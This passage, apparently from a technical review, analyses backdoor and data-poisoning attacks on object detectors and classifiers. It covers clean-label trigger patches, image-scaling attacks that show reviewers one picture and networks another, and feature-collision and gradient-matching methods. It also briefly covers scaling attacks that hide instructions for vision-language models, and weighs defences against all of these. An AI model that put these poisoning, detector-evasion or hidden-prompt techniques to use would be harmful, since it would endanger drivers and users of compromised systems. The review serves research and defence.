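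The disappearance attack removed only half of DETR's objects even with patches in every training image, yet the generation attack worked 94% of the time with patches in only 190. This may be because DETR's loss counts a labelled hair dryer ten times as much as a "no object" prediction, and DETR has to place a box on the hair dryer, which ties the prediction to the part of the image where the patch is. The generation attack also did better on Faster R-CNN, succeeding 91.9% of the time against 77.0% for disappearance. A possible reason is that training samples only a few of the many background anchors, but an image with one or two objects has so few positive anchors that most or all of them are sampled. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing the weights or the sampling.

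The poisoned COCO detector also reported phantom objects for 91.2% of triggers in BDD100K's driving scenes, so the trigger evidently works without the bathroom surroundings that clean detectors seem to use to find hair dryers. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) lists the hair dryer among the classes that depend on context, and covering sinks was one of the changes that most affected an early YOLO detector's score for that class.

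The success rate doesn't measure the size of the phantom box. Size matters in the motorway scenario because a car that judges distance partly by apparent size would react differently to a tiny pedestrian than to a large one. The hair dryers in training had boxes of many sizes around the patch, so the detector can learn little from the patch alone about how big the new box should be.

### Changing the trigger and the class

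Further experiments started with an opaque 30-by-30-pixel noise patch and hair dryers as the target, then varied one property at a time.

| Property changed | Setting | Triggers that produced the target class | mAP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in pixels | 30 × 30 | 99.1% | 43.4 |
| | 20 × 20 | 97.7% | 42.1 |
| | 10 × 10 | 86.0% | 43.7 |
| Opacity | 100% | 99.1% | 43.4 |
| | 80% | 99.7% | 42.8 |
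| | 50% | 95.3% | 43.1 |
| Pattern | Noise | 99.1% | 43.4 |
| | Copyright mark | 93.5% | 42.1 |
| | Melon | 95.1% | 42.9 |
| Target class | Hair dryer | 99.1% | 43.4 |
| | Toaster | 98.3% | 42.8 |
| | Scissors | 99.6% | 43.2 |

These results are more informative than those for disappearance, because the attacker can no longer make up for a weak trigger by patching every training image. Patch size matters most, with the smallest patch losing 13 points here but fewer than two in the disappearance attack. Part of the reason may be that a generation trigger has to raise a bare wall's score above the detection threshold by itself. In the invented detector, a contribution of +3 raises the wall's score only to 0.27, which is below the threshold. A small patch also leaves more of the hair dryer visible in training, so the network can learn more from the object and less from the patch.

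A large patch can also hide the object it is pasted on. Cheng and colleagues require the object to be much larger than the trigger when they test disappearance, but they state no such limit for the objects they poison in the generation attack. A 30-pixel patch at the centre of a hair dryer 30 pixels across hides it completely. The annotation then lists an object that nobody can see, which breaks their own definition of a clean-label attack. We don't know how many of the 190 pictures this affects, but the good results with half-transparent patches suggest that the attack doesn't depend on hiding the object.

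### Slower per epoch, faster per picture

Cheng and colleagues attribute the generation attack's slower start to the abstract features of a class, but the amount of exposure explains it at least as well. One epoch of the generation attack includes only 190 pictures with a trigger, compared with 59,000 patches in the disappearance attack. Per poisoned picture, the detector learned the generation backdoor far faster, which is evidence against the idea that linking a patch to a class is the harder task. The detector's confidence in a phantom object also has to rise from almost zero to a full detection, while the disappearance attack can benefit from weak detections early in training. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same number of patches and plot success against patches seen.

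### Two triggers in one detector

Cheng and colleagues also planted both backdoors in the same detector, each with its own trigger pattern. The attack success rate was 92.0% for disappearance and 98.7% for generation, close to the 93.5% and 99.1% measured on YOLOv3 with each attack alone. In their example, a copyright mark makes the detector miss an object, and a noise patch makes it detect a hair dryer that isn't there.

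This is good evidence for the mechanism. The noise patch made objects vanish in the main disappearance experiment, but here it makes the detector see objects that are not there. Its effect therefore depends on where it appeared in the training images, not on the pattern itself. The result also rules out the idea that a poisoned detector becomes erratic around any unfamiliar patch, since it has to tell the two patterns apart to respond to each as trained.

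### Does the detector still recognise an ordinary hair dryer?

For the target class, the mAP figures can't support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the poisoned detectors behave normally on clean images. In the last row of the invented example, the detector finds hair dryers with the trigger and misses those without it, because it never had to learn what a hair dryer looks like. If a real detector did the same, its owner would see almost no change in mAP.

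COCO has 80 classes, so losing a class completely lowers mAP by one eightieth of that class's score. Even clean detectors score very low on hair dryers. In the 2018 analysis of context, YOLO's average precision for them is 5 out of 100, and losing all of that would lower mAP by 0.06 points. *Real-Time Panoptic Segmentation from Dense Detections* (2019) covers a related task, in which a model outlines objects and surfaces pixel by pixel. Its clean model averaged 37.1 on COCO's classes but scored exactly zero on hair dryers.

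The other two target classes, toasters and scissors, contribute more to mAP. An ordinary COCO detector with an mAP of 40.9 scores about 36 on toasters and 27 on scissors, so losing them completely would lower mAP by roughly 0.5 and 0.3 points. In the experiments, mAP fell from 44.3 to 42.8 with toasters as the target and to 43.2 with scissors. Both drops are large enough to include the complete loss of the target class. They don't show that the class was lost, because mAP also varied by a point or more between the disappearance settings for no obvious reason.

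Cheng and colleagues do not report accuracy for the target class separately. Dunnett and colleagues repeated that paper's disappearance attack but not its generation attack. So the loss of the clean class is a prediction from the training setup that has not been tested on these detectors.

Related evidence comes from image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Some researchers add faint noise to photographs to stop companies from training on them. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) added such noise to every training picture of a bird in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When all the birds carried the same noise pattern, the trained classifier got almost every clean bird wrong but handled the other nine classes about as well as before. An owner looking only at the average over ten classes would have noticed the drop, but it would be much easier to miss in an average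 over 80.

*Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) shows that such classifiers learn to recognise the added patterns instead. The poisoning used a separate pattern for each class, and four poisoned classifiers labelled 86% to 100% of new images correctly when each image carried the pattern of its own class. When the pattern was chosen at random, accuracy fell to between 10% and 15%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

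The comparison with detectors isn't exact. Most of this noise covers the whole image, whereas a 30-pixel patch leaves most of a large hair dryer visible. Researchers also usually optimise the noise to be easy to learn, although *Unlearnable Examples* found that unoptimised random noise, with one pattern per class, did much of the damage later in training. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) adds that most of these studies train networks from scratch, but in practice people start from pre-trained weights, which may already contain useful features. The poisoned detectors probably got worse at detecting ordinary hair dryers, but how much worse is unknown.

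Testing this would require one extra number per experiment. Hair dryers are a poor class for the test because, if they are as rare in the 5,000 validation images as in training, only about eight images contain one. Separate training runs of ordinary detectors have given scores from 4 to 10 for this class. Scissors would be a better choice. The validation images must also be free of triggers, because a supplier who poisoned them too would make the target class look unusually accurate.

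### From hair dryers to people

A rare class such as hair dryers suits this attack in several ways that are easy to confuse with the strength of the attack itself. The attacker can put the trigger on every example by altering only a few pictures, which leaves no clean hair dryers to show the detector that the label applies without the trigger. The class is also hard to detect, so learning the trigger can reduce the training loss a lot. Changes in accuracy on the class barely affect mAP. However, only someone who controls the finished dataset can cover every example, because a person who contributes photographs can't alter the hair dryers in other people's.

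People, by contrast, appear in more than half of COCO's training images, so putting the trigger on all of them would mean altering some 60,000 images. If the attacker altered only 190, fewer than one in 300 images of people would carry the trigger. The network would learn to recognise people from the rest, and the trigger would then add little, because examples the network already recognises confidently change it less. With the loss −ln C, where C is the detector's confidence, the gradient on the logit from one positive example has size 1 − C. That is 0.73 for a hair dryer at a logit of −1 but 0.05 for a pedestrian at +3, about a fifteenth as much. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) describes the same difficulty in other clean-label attacks, where models tend to learn the class's own features before the trigger.

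The clean examples that weaken the trigger should also help the detector keep recognising the class. In *Unlearnable Examples*, a classifier reached 87% accuracy on clean images when 80% of its training images carried class-specific noise, slightly better than one trained on the clean 20% alone. When all the training images carried the noise, accuracy was 16%. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) found the same pattern for six kinds of noise, with accuracy between 70% and 82% when 90% of the images were altered. A detector with a partly poisoned "person" class would therefore probably still find ordinary people.

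No one has tested whether a detector would also report phantom objects of a common class when only some of that class's examples are poisoned. Cheng and colleagues motivate the generation attack with a false pedestrian on a motorway, but their targets were hair dryers, toasters and scissors, and they always poisoned every example of the class. The nearest evidence for a common class comes from laser scans, where Parsons and Li attached a trigger to a small fraction of the cars in their training scenes. The resulting detector reported cars where there were none in some test scenes, though their main aim was to make it misclassify pedestrians and cyclists as cars. They also optimised their patch rather than using an arbitrary one, adjusting the positions of its points until a stand-in detector they had trained confidently detected a car there.

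## Can an image be correctly labelled for a person and wrongly labelled for the model?

In the attacks of Cheng and colleagues, the reviewer sees the same picture that the network receives, including the square of noise. In practice, they often get different versions. A person checks a photograph at its original size, which may be 4,000 pixels across, but training software first shrinks it to the network's input size, often 640 pixels or less. In an image-scaling attack, the large photograph looks ordinary but turns into a different picture when software shrinks it. The reviewer has then approved boxes and class labels for a picture that the network never receives.

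### How shrinking can replace a picture

Software computes each pixel of the small picture from one or more pixels of the large one. The quickest method copies one pixel from each block and ignores the others. The grid below shows the brightness of a patch of pale wall, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Four of its 36 pixels are almost black.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
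| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 200 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

To shrink the patch to two pixels by two, the software divides it into four blocks of nine pixels. If it copies the middle pixel of each block, each result is 20, and the pale wall becomes an almost black square. If it averages each block, each result is (8 × 200 + 20) / 9 = 180, and the wall stays pale. To get an almost black square by averaging, an attacker would have to darken each block until its mean was 20, which anyone looking at the large picture would notice.

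Most software works somewhere between these extremes. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, analysed the resizing functions of three image libraries that are common in machine learning: OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow's own. These functions move a window across the large image and take a weighted average of the pixels inside it. The step from one position to the next is the scaling ratio β, the side of the large image divided by the same side of the small one. If the window is σ pixels wide, and both numbers are the same horizontally and vertically, the share of pixels that affect the result is

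r ≤ (σ / β)²

When the step is longer than the window, the window skips pixels. Bilinear interpolation, a common default, uses a window two pixels wide in OpenCV and TensorFlow. At most 16% of the pixels therefore affect the output at a ratio of 5, and at most 4% at a ratio of 10. Pillow widens the window in proportion to the ratio, a kind of smoothing called antialiasing, so every pixel affects the output.

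Quiring and colleagues also tested whether people notice the manipulation, by showing 36 participants manipulated images and asking which classes of object they could see. Participants missed most of the hidden pictures at ratios above 5 with OpenCV and TensorFlow, but they spotted the hidden class every time with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

Xiao and colleagues introduced the attack in 2019. It amounts to an optimisation problem:

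minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

Here S is the large picture the reviewer should see, T is the small picture the network should receive, and Δ is the change to S. The attacker wants the smallest total change that keeps every pixel of the shrunken result within ε of T. The detector does not appear in the formula, so the attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the final size. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applied the idea to the training data of image classifiers, where each picture has a single label. The attack is harder to apply to object detectors because a picture usually has several boxes, and most of them must still fit after the swap.

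### A person who appears only in training

Ma and colleagues solved that problem in *TransCAB*. They start with a photograph of a person wearing the trigger, a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. They erase the person with an editing tool that fills the gap with plausible background. The reviewer sees a large version of the edited scene, while the network receives the unedited photograph.

In their example, the reviewer sees a bicycle and a pedestrian, each with a correct box. Shrinking the image reveals a second person in the same scene, wearing the T-shirt, with no box. Training treats that person as background, so the network gets a direct example of a visible person with the trigger counting as "no object". The background patches of Cheng and colleagues never provide such an example.

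In the misclassification attack, the reviewer sees a dining table, correctly boxed and labelled "diningtable". In the shrunken picture that the network trains on, the same box surrounds the T-shirt wearer, so the network learns to report the wearer as a dining table.

How well the swap stays hidden depends on the size ratio between the large picture and the small one. When the large picture was five times the size of the small one, Ma and colleagues found the hidden person hard to see. When it was three times the size, they could see a faint figure on close inspection. They judged this by eye and did not test it with independent reviewers.

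### Why the two pictures must match everywhere else

Shrinking an image changes only the box coordinates in its annotation file, which are rescaled. If the hidden picture shows a different scene, the boxes land in arbitrary places on it. To test how much this matters, Ma and colleagues paired each hidden picture with an unrelated photograph and kept that photograph's boxes.

In the disappearance attack, the detector still missed the T-shirt wearer about as often as before, but it also missed other people in the frame and, in most cases, other objects such as bicycles. The hidden pictures showed a T-shirt surrounded by people and objects that almost never had a box in the right place, so the detector learned to suppress all of them when the T-shirt was present. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1–2%.

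The experiments on background patches did not show how far a trigger's effect reaches, though correctly boxed objects nearby should limit it. When Ma and colleagues in effect removed those boxes, the suppression spread across the scene.

Without matching pictures, the misclassification attack's success rate fell to almost 0%, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 3%. To learn to label the wearer as a dining table, the network needs a "diningtable" box around the wearer, and a random photograph almost never has one in the right place.

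### The test on sixteen videos

Ma and colleagues filmed people wearing the actual T-shirt, whereas Cheng and colleagues pasted digital patches on test images. They recorded 16 videos (10,798 frames) indoors and outdoors, varying the lighting, distance, angle and number of people. Some people wore the same style of shirt in yellow, red or black, which was not supposed to set off the backdoor. The training set was 14,041 images from PASCAL VOC. For the results below, they poisoned 20 of these (0.14%).

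| Goal | Detector | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | YOLOv4, 416-pixel input | 91.6% |
| Disappearance | YOLOv3, 416-pixel input | 86.4% |
| Disappearance | YOLOv4, 512-pixel input | 95.2% |
| Disappearance | CenterNet, 512-pixel input | 36.1% |
| Misclassification | Faster R-CNN | about 93% |
| Misclassification | YOLOv4 and CenterNet | below 80% |

Accuracy on ordinary VOC test images hardly changed. CenterNet, a one-stage detector without anchors, was the most resistant to poisoning. Poisoning a larger share of the images raised its disappearance rate above 80%, but not its misclassification rate.

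Twenty pictures is very few, and a shirt that works on video is stronger evidence of a practical threat than a pasted square. But the averages are less reliable than they look. Success for YOLOv4 ranged from 52% to 100% between videos, and it also depended on which 20 pictures were used. One randomly chosen set gave 59% and another 94%. Ma and colleagues compared these two sets and concluded that good sets show the shirt from the front and cover the scenes evenly. They then reported three sets that meet these criteria, with averages of 90.0%, 94.3% and 90.8%. The 94.3% average matches that of the successful random set to two decimal places, so the two are probably the same set. They also derived the criteria from results on the same videos they then used for testing.

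Ma and colleagues also report no miss rate for a clean detector on the same frames, although any detector will miss some people who are far away or partly hidden. The poisoned pictures came from six scenes, and the videos show six types of scene. If these are the same places, we can learn little from the test about a shirt worn somewhere new.

With openly changed labels, disappearance had been harder to achieve than misclassification, which Dunnett and colleagues attributed to the surplus of background examples. Ma and colleagues found disappearance easier for YOLOv4 and CenterNet, but explained it by the same imbalance. They reasoned that an unboxed person falls inside many background examples, while a mislabelled one falls inside only a few positive examples. They think misclassification worked so well on Faster R-CNN because it trains on a more balanced sample. Neither explanation is secure,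 because the same imbalance is used to explain opposite results and the studies also differ in trigger, dataset and test.

### Traffic cones on the road

Before *TransCAB*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) had applied the idea to driving in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They attacked networks that trace lane boundaries. These networks output lines of points, not classes, so the attacker aims to send the vehicle in the wrong direction. The trigger is two traffic cones close together in the next lane, one upright and one fallen over. The arrangement looks natural on a road, but Han and colleagues did not find it in common traffic datasets.

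The clean-annotation version starts with a photograph of a road that bends right, with correctly drawn boundaries. The attacker adds the cones to a second photograph, of a road that bends left, then alters the first photograph slightly so that it turns into the second when scaled down. A reviewer sees a right-hand bend with matching boundaries and no cones, but the network receives the left-hand bend with cones and is trained to steer right.

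The attack works even though the two photographs show different roads, whereas unmatched pictures ruined misclassification in *TransCAB*. This is probably because the mismatch is what the network is meant to learn here. Han and colleagues choose pairs of roads that bend in opposite directions, so they want the network to output boundaries from the wrong road. There are also no bicycles or bystanders whose boxes must be preserved.

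They measured success by the angle between the true and predicted directions of travel. With fewer than 3% of training images poisoned, the cones turned the predictions of four networks by 21° to 35° on average, compared with at most 4.3° for clean networks. Errors on images without cones changed by no more than 0.2°. In a road test with real cones, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into trees. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of about 96%, which is hard to reconcile with its results. According to its appendix, a conventional success rate was very low because it counts every lane boundary in the image, not just those of the vehicle's own lane.

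It is less clear that the poisoned photographs would pass review. In the paper's worked example, the large picture measures 1,280 by 720 pixels, which gives scaling ratios between 1.6 and 4 for the four networks. Quiring and colleagues found that most people overlook the change at higher ratios than these. One of the networks uses Pillow's bilinear method, and participants in Quiring's study always spotted the hidden picture when that method was used. Two road scenes resemble each other more than two random photographs do, which would help the attacker, but Han and colleagues did not ask anyone to look for the manipulation.

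### Are these annotations clean?

The annotations can be called clean because every box and label fits the picture the supplier hands over. This report uses that definition, which matches what a reviewer can check, since customers inspect the data they receive. Han and colleagues add that resizing and training usually run as one automatic process, so nobody looks at the resized pictures.

The argument against calling these labels correct is that the network trains only on the resized image. In that image, a person is in plain view without a box, or is labelled as a dining table. Han and colleagues admit that the annotation "will become poisoned after the image scaling function", and they expect the same effect as from their version with openly false boundaries. In terms of what the network trains on, the *TransCAB* disappearance attack is the same as the one Chan and colleagues carried out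 by deleting boxes.

Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on the question. A scaling attack belongs with the clean-annotation attacks when the concern is whether poisoned data could get past the people who check it. But it is not evidence that a detector can learn a backdoor from correctly labelled images, because the labels are wrong for the images the network trains on. The experiments of Cheng and colleagues do bear on this, since their boxes remain correct at any image size.

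A reviewer who looks at the shrunken pictures can catch a scaling attack, but would find every box correct in the street photograph with noise on the wall. A trusted detector that resizes images in the same way would detect the person in the T-shirt and reveal the missing box. Methods for repairing missing labels, such as *SparseDet*, might also help, because an unboxed person looks like an object and a patch of noise does not. Nobody has tried these repairs on a scaling attack.

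### Finding the hidden pictures

*Decamouflage* (2020) proposed three kinds of automatic check. The first shrinks an image, enlarges it back to its original size and compares the result with the original, since any hidden picture will appear in the result. The second compares the image with a filtered copy. The third looks for unusual peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the picture as a sum of waves. Ma and colleagues ran all three on 34 of their attack images and 34 benign ones.

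| Check | Attack images missed | Benign images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and enlarge, pixel error, default threshold | 38.2% | 17.6% |
| Shrink and enlarge, pixel error, higher threshold | 44.1% | 0% |
| Shrink and enlarge, structural similarity | 76.4% | 17.6% |
| Filtered copy, either measure | 100% | 0% |
| Frequency peaks | 29.4% | 55.9% |

The attack needs the visible and hidden pictures to match everywhere except around one person, so a comparison of whole images finds little difference. Ma and colleagues conclude that detection is ineffective, which seems too strong for the second row. That check caught 19 of 34 attack images without a false alarm, and an owner who confirms even one such image knows that the supplier can't be trusted. But Ma and colleagues set the check's threshold themselves, and 34 benign images are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. Even with no false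 alarms in 34 images, the true rate could still be about 8%, which would mean more than 1,100 false alarms in their training set.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, ran a much larger test with 585 attack images for each resizing method. When the hidden picture replaced the whole image, the best checks were right 99% to 100% of the time. When it added only a small black square, the older checks did no better than guessing, while their own best method was right 90% of the time. That method looks for peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which appear because a scaling attack alters pixels at regular intervals. A defender can calculate where the peaks will be from the image's sizes before and after resizing.

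That 90% is an average over attack and benign images, and corresponds to catching about 81% of the attack images while flagging 1% of the benign ones. In a dataset like that of Ma and colleagues, the check would find 16 of the 20 poisoned images and flag about 150 benign ones, few enough to inspect by hand. The method might do better against *TransCAB*, because a whole person covers more of the image than the square did and larger shapes were easier to find in this test, but it has not been tried on that attack.

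An attacker who knows about the check can defeat it. Quiring and colleagues cut its accuracy from 87% to 49% by weakening the frequencies it relies on, and the hidden triggers still worked about as often as before. Checks that compare small patches of the image were less accurate to begin with, at about 76%, but are harder to evade, so Quiring and colleagues recommend using both kinds together.

### Stopping the swap

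Prevention is easier than detection because an attack image made for one input size fails at another. Ma and colleagues therefore advise owners to avoid the usual sizes. An attacker could prepare a separate set of images for each common size, and 60 poisoned pictures would cover the three that YOLOv4 has. But the attacker would have to guess an uncommon size that the owner keeps private.

They also suggest resizing each large image to a random intermediate size first, then to the final one. The first step samples pixels the attacker did not plan for. The intermediate width and height should not be whole multiples of the final ones, because the hidden picture can occasionally survive if they are. Ma and colleagues say that experiments confirmed the method but give no figures.

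The order of the image-processing steps matters. Han and colleagues trained their detectors with random rescaling, a routine way to add variety to training data, but the attack still succeeded, presumably because the rescaling came after the image had been shrunk. They suggest randomly cropping or rotating images before resizing them. They expect less protection from switching between resizing functions at random, since an attacker can include poisoned images for each function.

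Antialiasing removes the cause, and *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) explains that an attacker would then have to alter the large picture extensively. A faint trace can remain, as in the grid above, where averaging changed the wall from 200 to 180. In the classifier experiments of Quiring and colleagues, such traces were too weak to produce the attacker's class but sometimes caused other errors. They therefore also developed a filter that rebuilds each sampled pixel from the median of its neighbours, and found that even attackers who knew about it could not defeat it without visible damage. Han and colleagues report that the cones were still there after they applied median filtering to one of their images. One image is weak evidence against a systematic test, but at the low scaling ratios Han and colleagues used, an attacker has to change so many pixels that the neighbours may be altered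 too.

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found most scaling defences ineffective once an attacker also exploits weaknesses in the network behind them. The paper covers attacks on already trained models through their input images, so it doesn't show that poisoned training data would get past the same defences.

### What current software does

Recent research on scaling attacks has largely turned to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) hides a written instruction that becomes legible only when the image is shrunk. The security firm used this technique to extract a user's data through Google's Gemini CLI and reported that it also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and other products. *Chameleon* (2025) adjusts the hidden content according to the target's responses and succeeded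 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for fixed attacks. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if a model misses the hidden content at 512 pixels and recovers it at 64. None of these attacks involves training data, but they exploit the same resizing step.

Detection software still often resizes images without antialiasing. Ultralytics' *GPU-Accelerated Preprocessing with NVIDIA DALI*, a guide to deploying current YOLO models, describes the standard procedure as resizing to 640 by 640 pixels with OpenCV's bilinear method, which does not antialias. NVIDIA's faster replacement antialiases by default, and the guide includes a step to turn this off so that the results match. The guide covers deployment, but training images probably go through similar resizing, since a mismatch between the two can reduce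 accuracy. Albumentations' *LetterBox*, a tool for preparing training images in the YOLO style, has the same OpenCV default.

The general-purpose resize function in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, smooths images by default. Its Faster R-CNN models use a separate resizing step, which in Debian's build of version 0.21 is bilinear without antialiasing. If a developer lists several sizes, that step picks one at random for each training image, which gives some accidental protection.

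A dataset's exposure to this attack depends mostly on the size of its images. A 640-pixel YOLO model shrinks a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels by a factor of 6.25, so at most about 10% of the original pixels affect the resized image. For Faster R-CNN with a common setting of 800 pixels on the shorter side, the factor is 3.75 and the share is up to 28%, which makes a hidden picture harder to conceal. Images in COCO are at most 640 pixels long, so a 640-pixel model does not shrink them. If a supplier added a few very large photographs to such a collection, a simple list of image dimensions would reveal them.

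## Can correct labels teach a detector to confuse one class with another?

An image-scaling attack can make a detector report a person as a dining table because the network trains on a false label. If the labels stay correct at every image size, misclassification is the hardest of the three goals. An attacker who wants pedestrians reported as cars can only put the trigger on correctly labelled cars. At test time the trigger is on a pedestrian, whose head, arms and legs the detector has learned to recognise from thousands of examples. The trigger has to outweigh those features, whereas a trigger on a bare wall has no competing object.

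Suppose a detector gives each region one score for "car" and one for "person", and converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

p(car) = e^(s_car) / (e^(s_car) + e^(s_person))

An ordinary car scores 5 for "car" and 0 for "person", and a pedestrian scores the reverse. The trigger adds a fixed amount to the "car" score.

| Trigger's contribution to "car" | Training loss, car with trigger | p(car), pedestrian with trigger |
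|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0067 | 0.007 |
| +2 | 0.0009 | 0.05 |
| +6 | 0.00002 | 0.73 |

Only the trigger in the last row works, but its loss is less than 0.007 below the first row's, because the detector recognises cars well enough without the trigger. No training image shows the trigger on a pedestrian, so the last row has no other advantage in the loss.

A higher "car" score may not be enough to replace a "person" label either. YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 score each class independently, so a trigger could add a "car" box and leave the "person" box in place, and a vehicle that detects both would still brake for the person. Training on cars that carry the trigger pushes the "person" score towards zero wherever the trigger appears, but only as weakly as for a patch on a plain wall, because that score is already close to zero on a car.

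Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) added a small black-and-white pattern to correctly labelled images from one CIFAR-10 class at a time. Even when a quarter of the class carried the pattern, the attack succeeded on more than half of the test images for only one of the ten classes. An attack that used the same pattern but changed the labels needed about 75 images in a training set of 50,000.

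### Making the object harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues reasoned that a network ignores the trigger when it can already classify the image without it. They therefore altered the poisoned images slightly before adding the trigger, so that the network would need the trigger to get them right. The more effective of their two methods searches for the small change that most confuses a separately trained classifier:

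x_adv = the x′ that maximises L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, L is the classifier's loss, and ε limits the size of the change so that a person still sees the same object. The other method uses an image generator to blend the image partway towards another class.

In the invented detector, suppose the alteration lowers a car's "car" score from 5 to −1. The loss on that car is 1.31 without the trigger and 0.007 with a trigger that adds 6 to the score, so training strongly favours the trigger that also works on pedestrians.

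With 75 poisoned images, or 1.5% of one class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten target classes. During training, the network's loss was low on the poisoned images but stayed high on the same images without the trigger. This supports the explanation that the network was relying on the trigger to classify them.

Making an image hard to recognise is not enough. When Turner and colleagues added random noise to the poisoned images, a little noise strengthened the attack and a lot weakened it. They suggest that a model needs only a weak association between trigger and class to fit an image with hardly any recognisable features, and that a weak association fails on a clear picture of something else. The optimised alterations work better because they add features of a wrong class, which the trigger has to overcome during training, much as it would in the missing example.

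The same experiments suggest that the generation attack could make a detector worse at recognising hair dryers without the patch. When every image of the target class was poisoned, the classifier got all the clean images of that class wrong. But the poisoned images had also been altered to be hard to recognise, so an ordinary patch on every hair dryer might do less damage.

In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training procedure and has data like the victim's. The attacker doesn't need the victim's trained model, because the alterations come from a separate classifier. Turner and colleagues also tried mixing the pixels of two images, which needs no model. This was generally weaker, but still better than a plain trigger.

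Scenes with many objects would complicate this approach. Training matches several predictions or regions to one car and scores each for presence, class and position. The alteration would have to make the car hard to classify but leave it easy to find. If the car also became hard to find, the network might learn to use the trigger as evidence that some object is present, which would not make it label a pedestrian as a car. A region's features also depend on its surroundings, so altering a car could disturb the detection of a pedestrian beside it.

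### Blending two classes inside the network

Another approach keeps the trigger out of the training data altogether. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) altered images of the target class so that the network represents them like images of another class with the trigger on them. Researchers call this feature collision, because two pictures that look different to a person end up in nearly the same place in the network's internal representation. For a poisoned image z, the attacker solves

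minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

Here t is an ordinary image of the target class, s̃ is an image of the source class with the trigger pasted on it, and f maps an image to the network's internal features. The limit ε was 16 brightness levels out of 255. If the target is "car" and the source is "pedestrian", z looks like a car and is correctly labeled "car", but its features are much like those of a pedestrian with the trigger, so the label conflicts with the features. Training then moves the boundary between the classes until pedestrians with the trigger fall on the car side.

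Saha and colleagues tested the attack on ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each pair, they retrained only the last layer of a network, using 800 clean target images and 100 poisoned ones. The trigger covered less than 2% of the test image. It cut accuracy on the source class to 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean network. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed at 98.2%. A label-changing attack with as many poisoned images was only slightly stronger, cutting accuracy to 42.4%.

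These results depend on the attacker knowing f, the part of the network that the victim doesn't retrain. In a variant that used features from an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer, but 64.6% when the victim retrained three layers. The attack also weakened when the trigger had to work on more than one source class. A 20-class classifier assigned 69.3% of triggered images to the target class when they all came from one chosen class, but only 30.7% when they came from any class.

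Many detectors start from publicly available weights, so an attacker could make a good guess at f. But training a detector usually changes many of those weights, and such changes weakened the attack. The attacker would also have more features to match. A classifier condenses the whole picture into one list of numbers, whereas a detector computes features for many positions or regions, several of which may count as positive examples for the same car. The attacker would have to make the features of all of these resemble those of a pedestrian with a trigger, even though the annotated box still has the shape of a car.

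Cheng and colleagues use plain patches that don't match any internal features, so their success rates are not evidence that blending features works on detectors. Parsons and Li mistakenly cite these patches as an example of feature collision. We know of no published attack that blends features in a camera-based detector's training images and leaves the boxes untouched, though one may exist.

### Altered photographs and real objects

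Later work on classifiers used optimised alterations to plant backdoors triggered by everyday objects. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, photographed cats with a tennis ball and volunteers wearing sunglasses. They wanted an animal classifier to mistake a cat with a ball for a fox, a kangaroo or another animal, and a face classifier to mistake a person in sunglasses for someone else.

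They also tried simply adding correctly labelled photographs of the target person in sunglasses. This never worked for four of the five pairs of people, even when such photographs made up 10% of the target person's images. It worked 81.5% of the time for the fifth pair, probably because the target person already wore similar glasses in ordinary photographs. This is further evidence that a trigger seen only on the target class rarely overrides the features of another class.

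Their most effective method, gradient matching, alters images of the target class and adds no visible trigger. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the network's weights. The attacker works out the gradient that mislabelled photographs of the source person in sunglasses would produce, g_adv, then alters correctly labelled images until their gradient, g_poison, points the same way:

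minimise 1 − (g_poison · g_adv) / (‖g_poison‖ × ‖g_adv‖)

The expression is zero when the two directions match, and the network then learns from correct labels roughly what it would have learned from false ones.

With 5% to 10% of the target class's images altered by up to 16 brightness levels, the sunglasses worked 85% to 100% of the time and the tennis ball only 5% to 36%. Dao and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses hide the eyes, which a face classifier depends on, while the ball leaves the cat's features visible and can't outweigh them. A version of Saha and colleagues' feature-matching method never worked more than 1% of the time on the animals.

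A badge on a pedestrian's jacket is more like the tennis ball than the sunglasses, because most of the person stays visible. Other objects, or the same object on other people, also sometimes set off the backdoors by accident, which could give the attack away.

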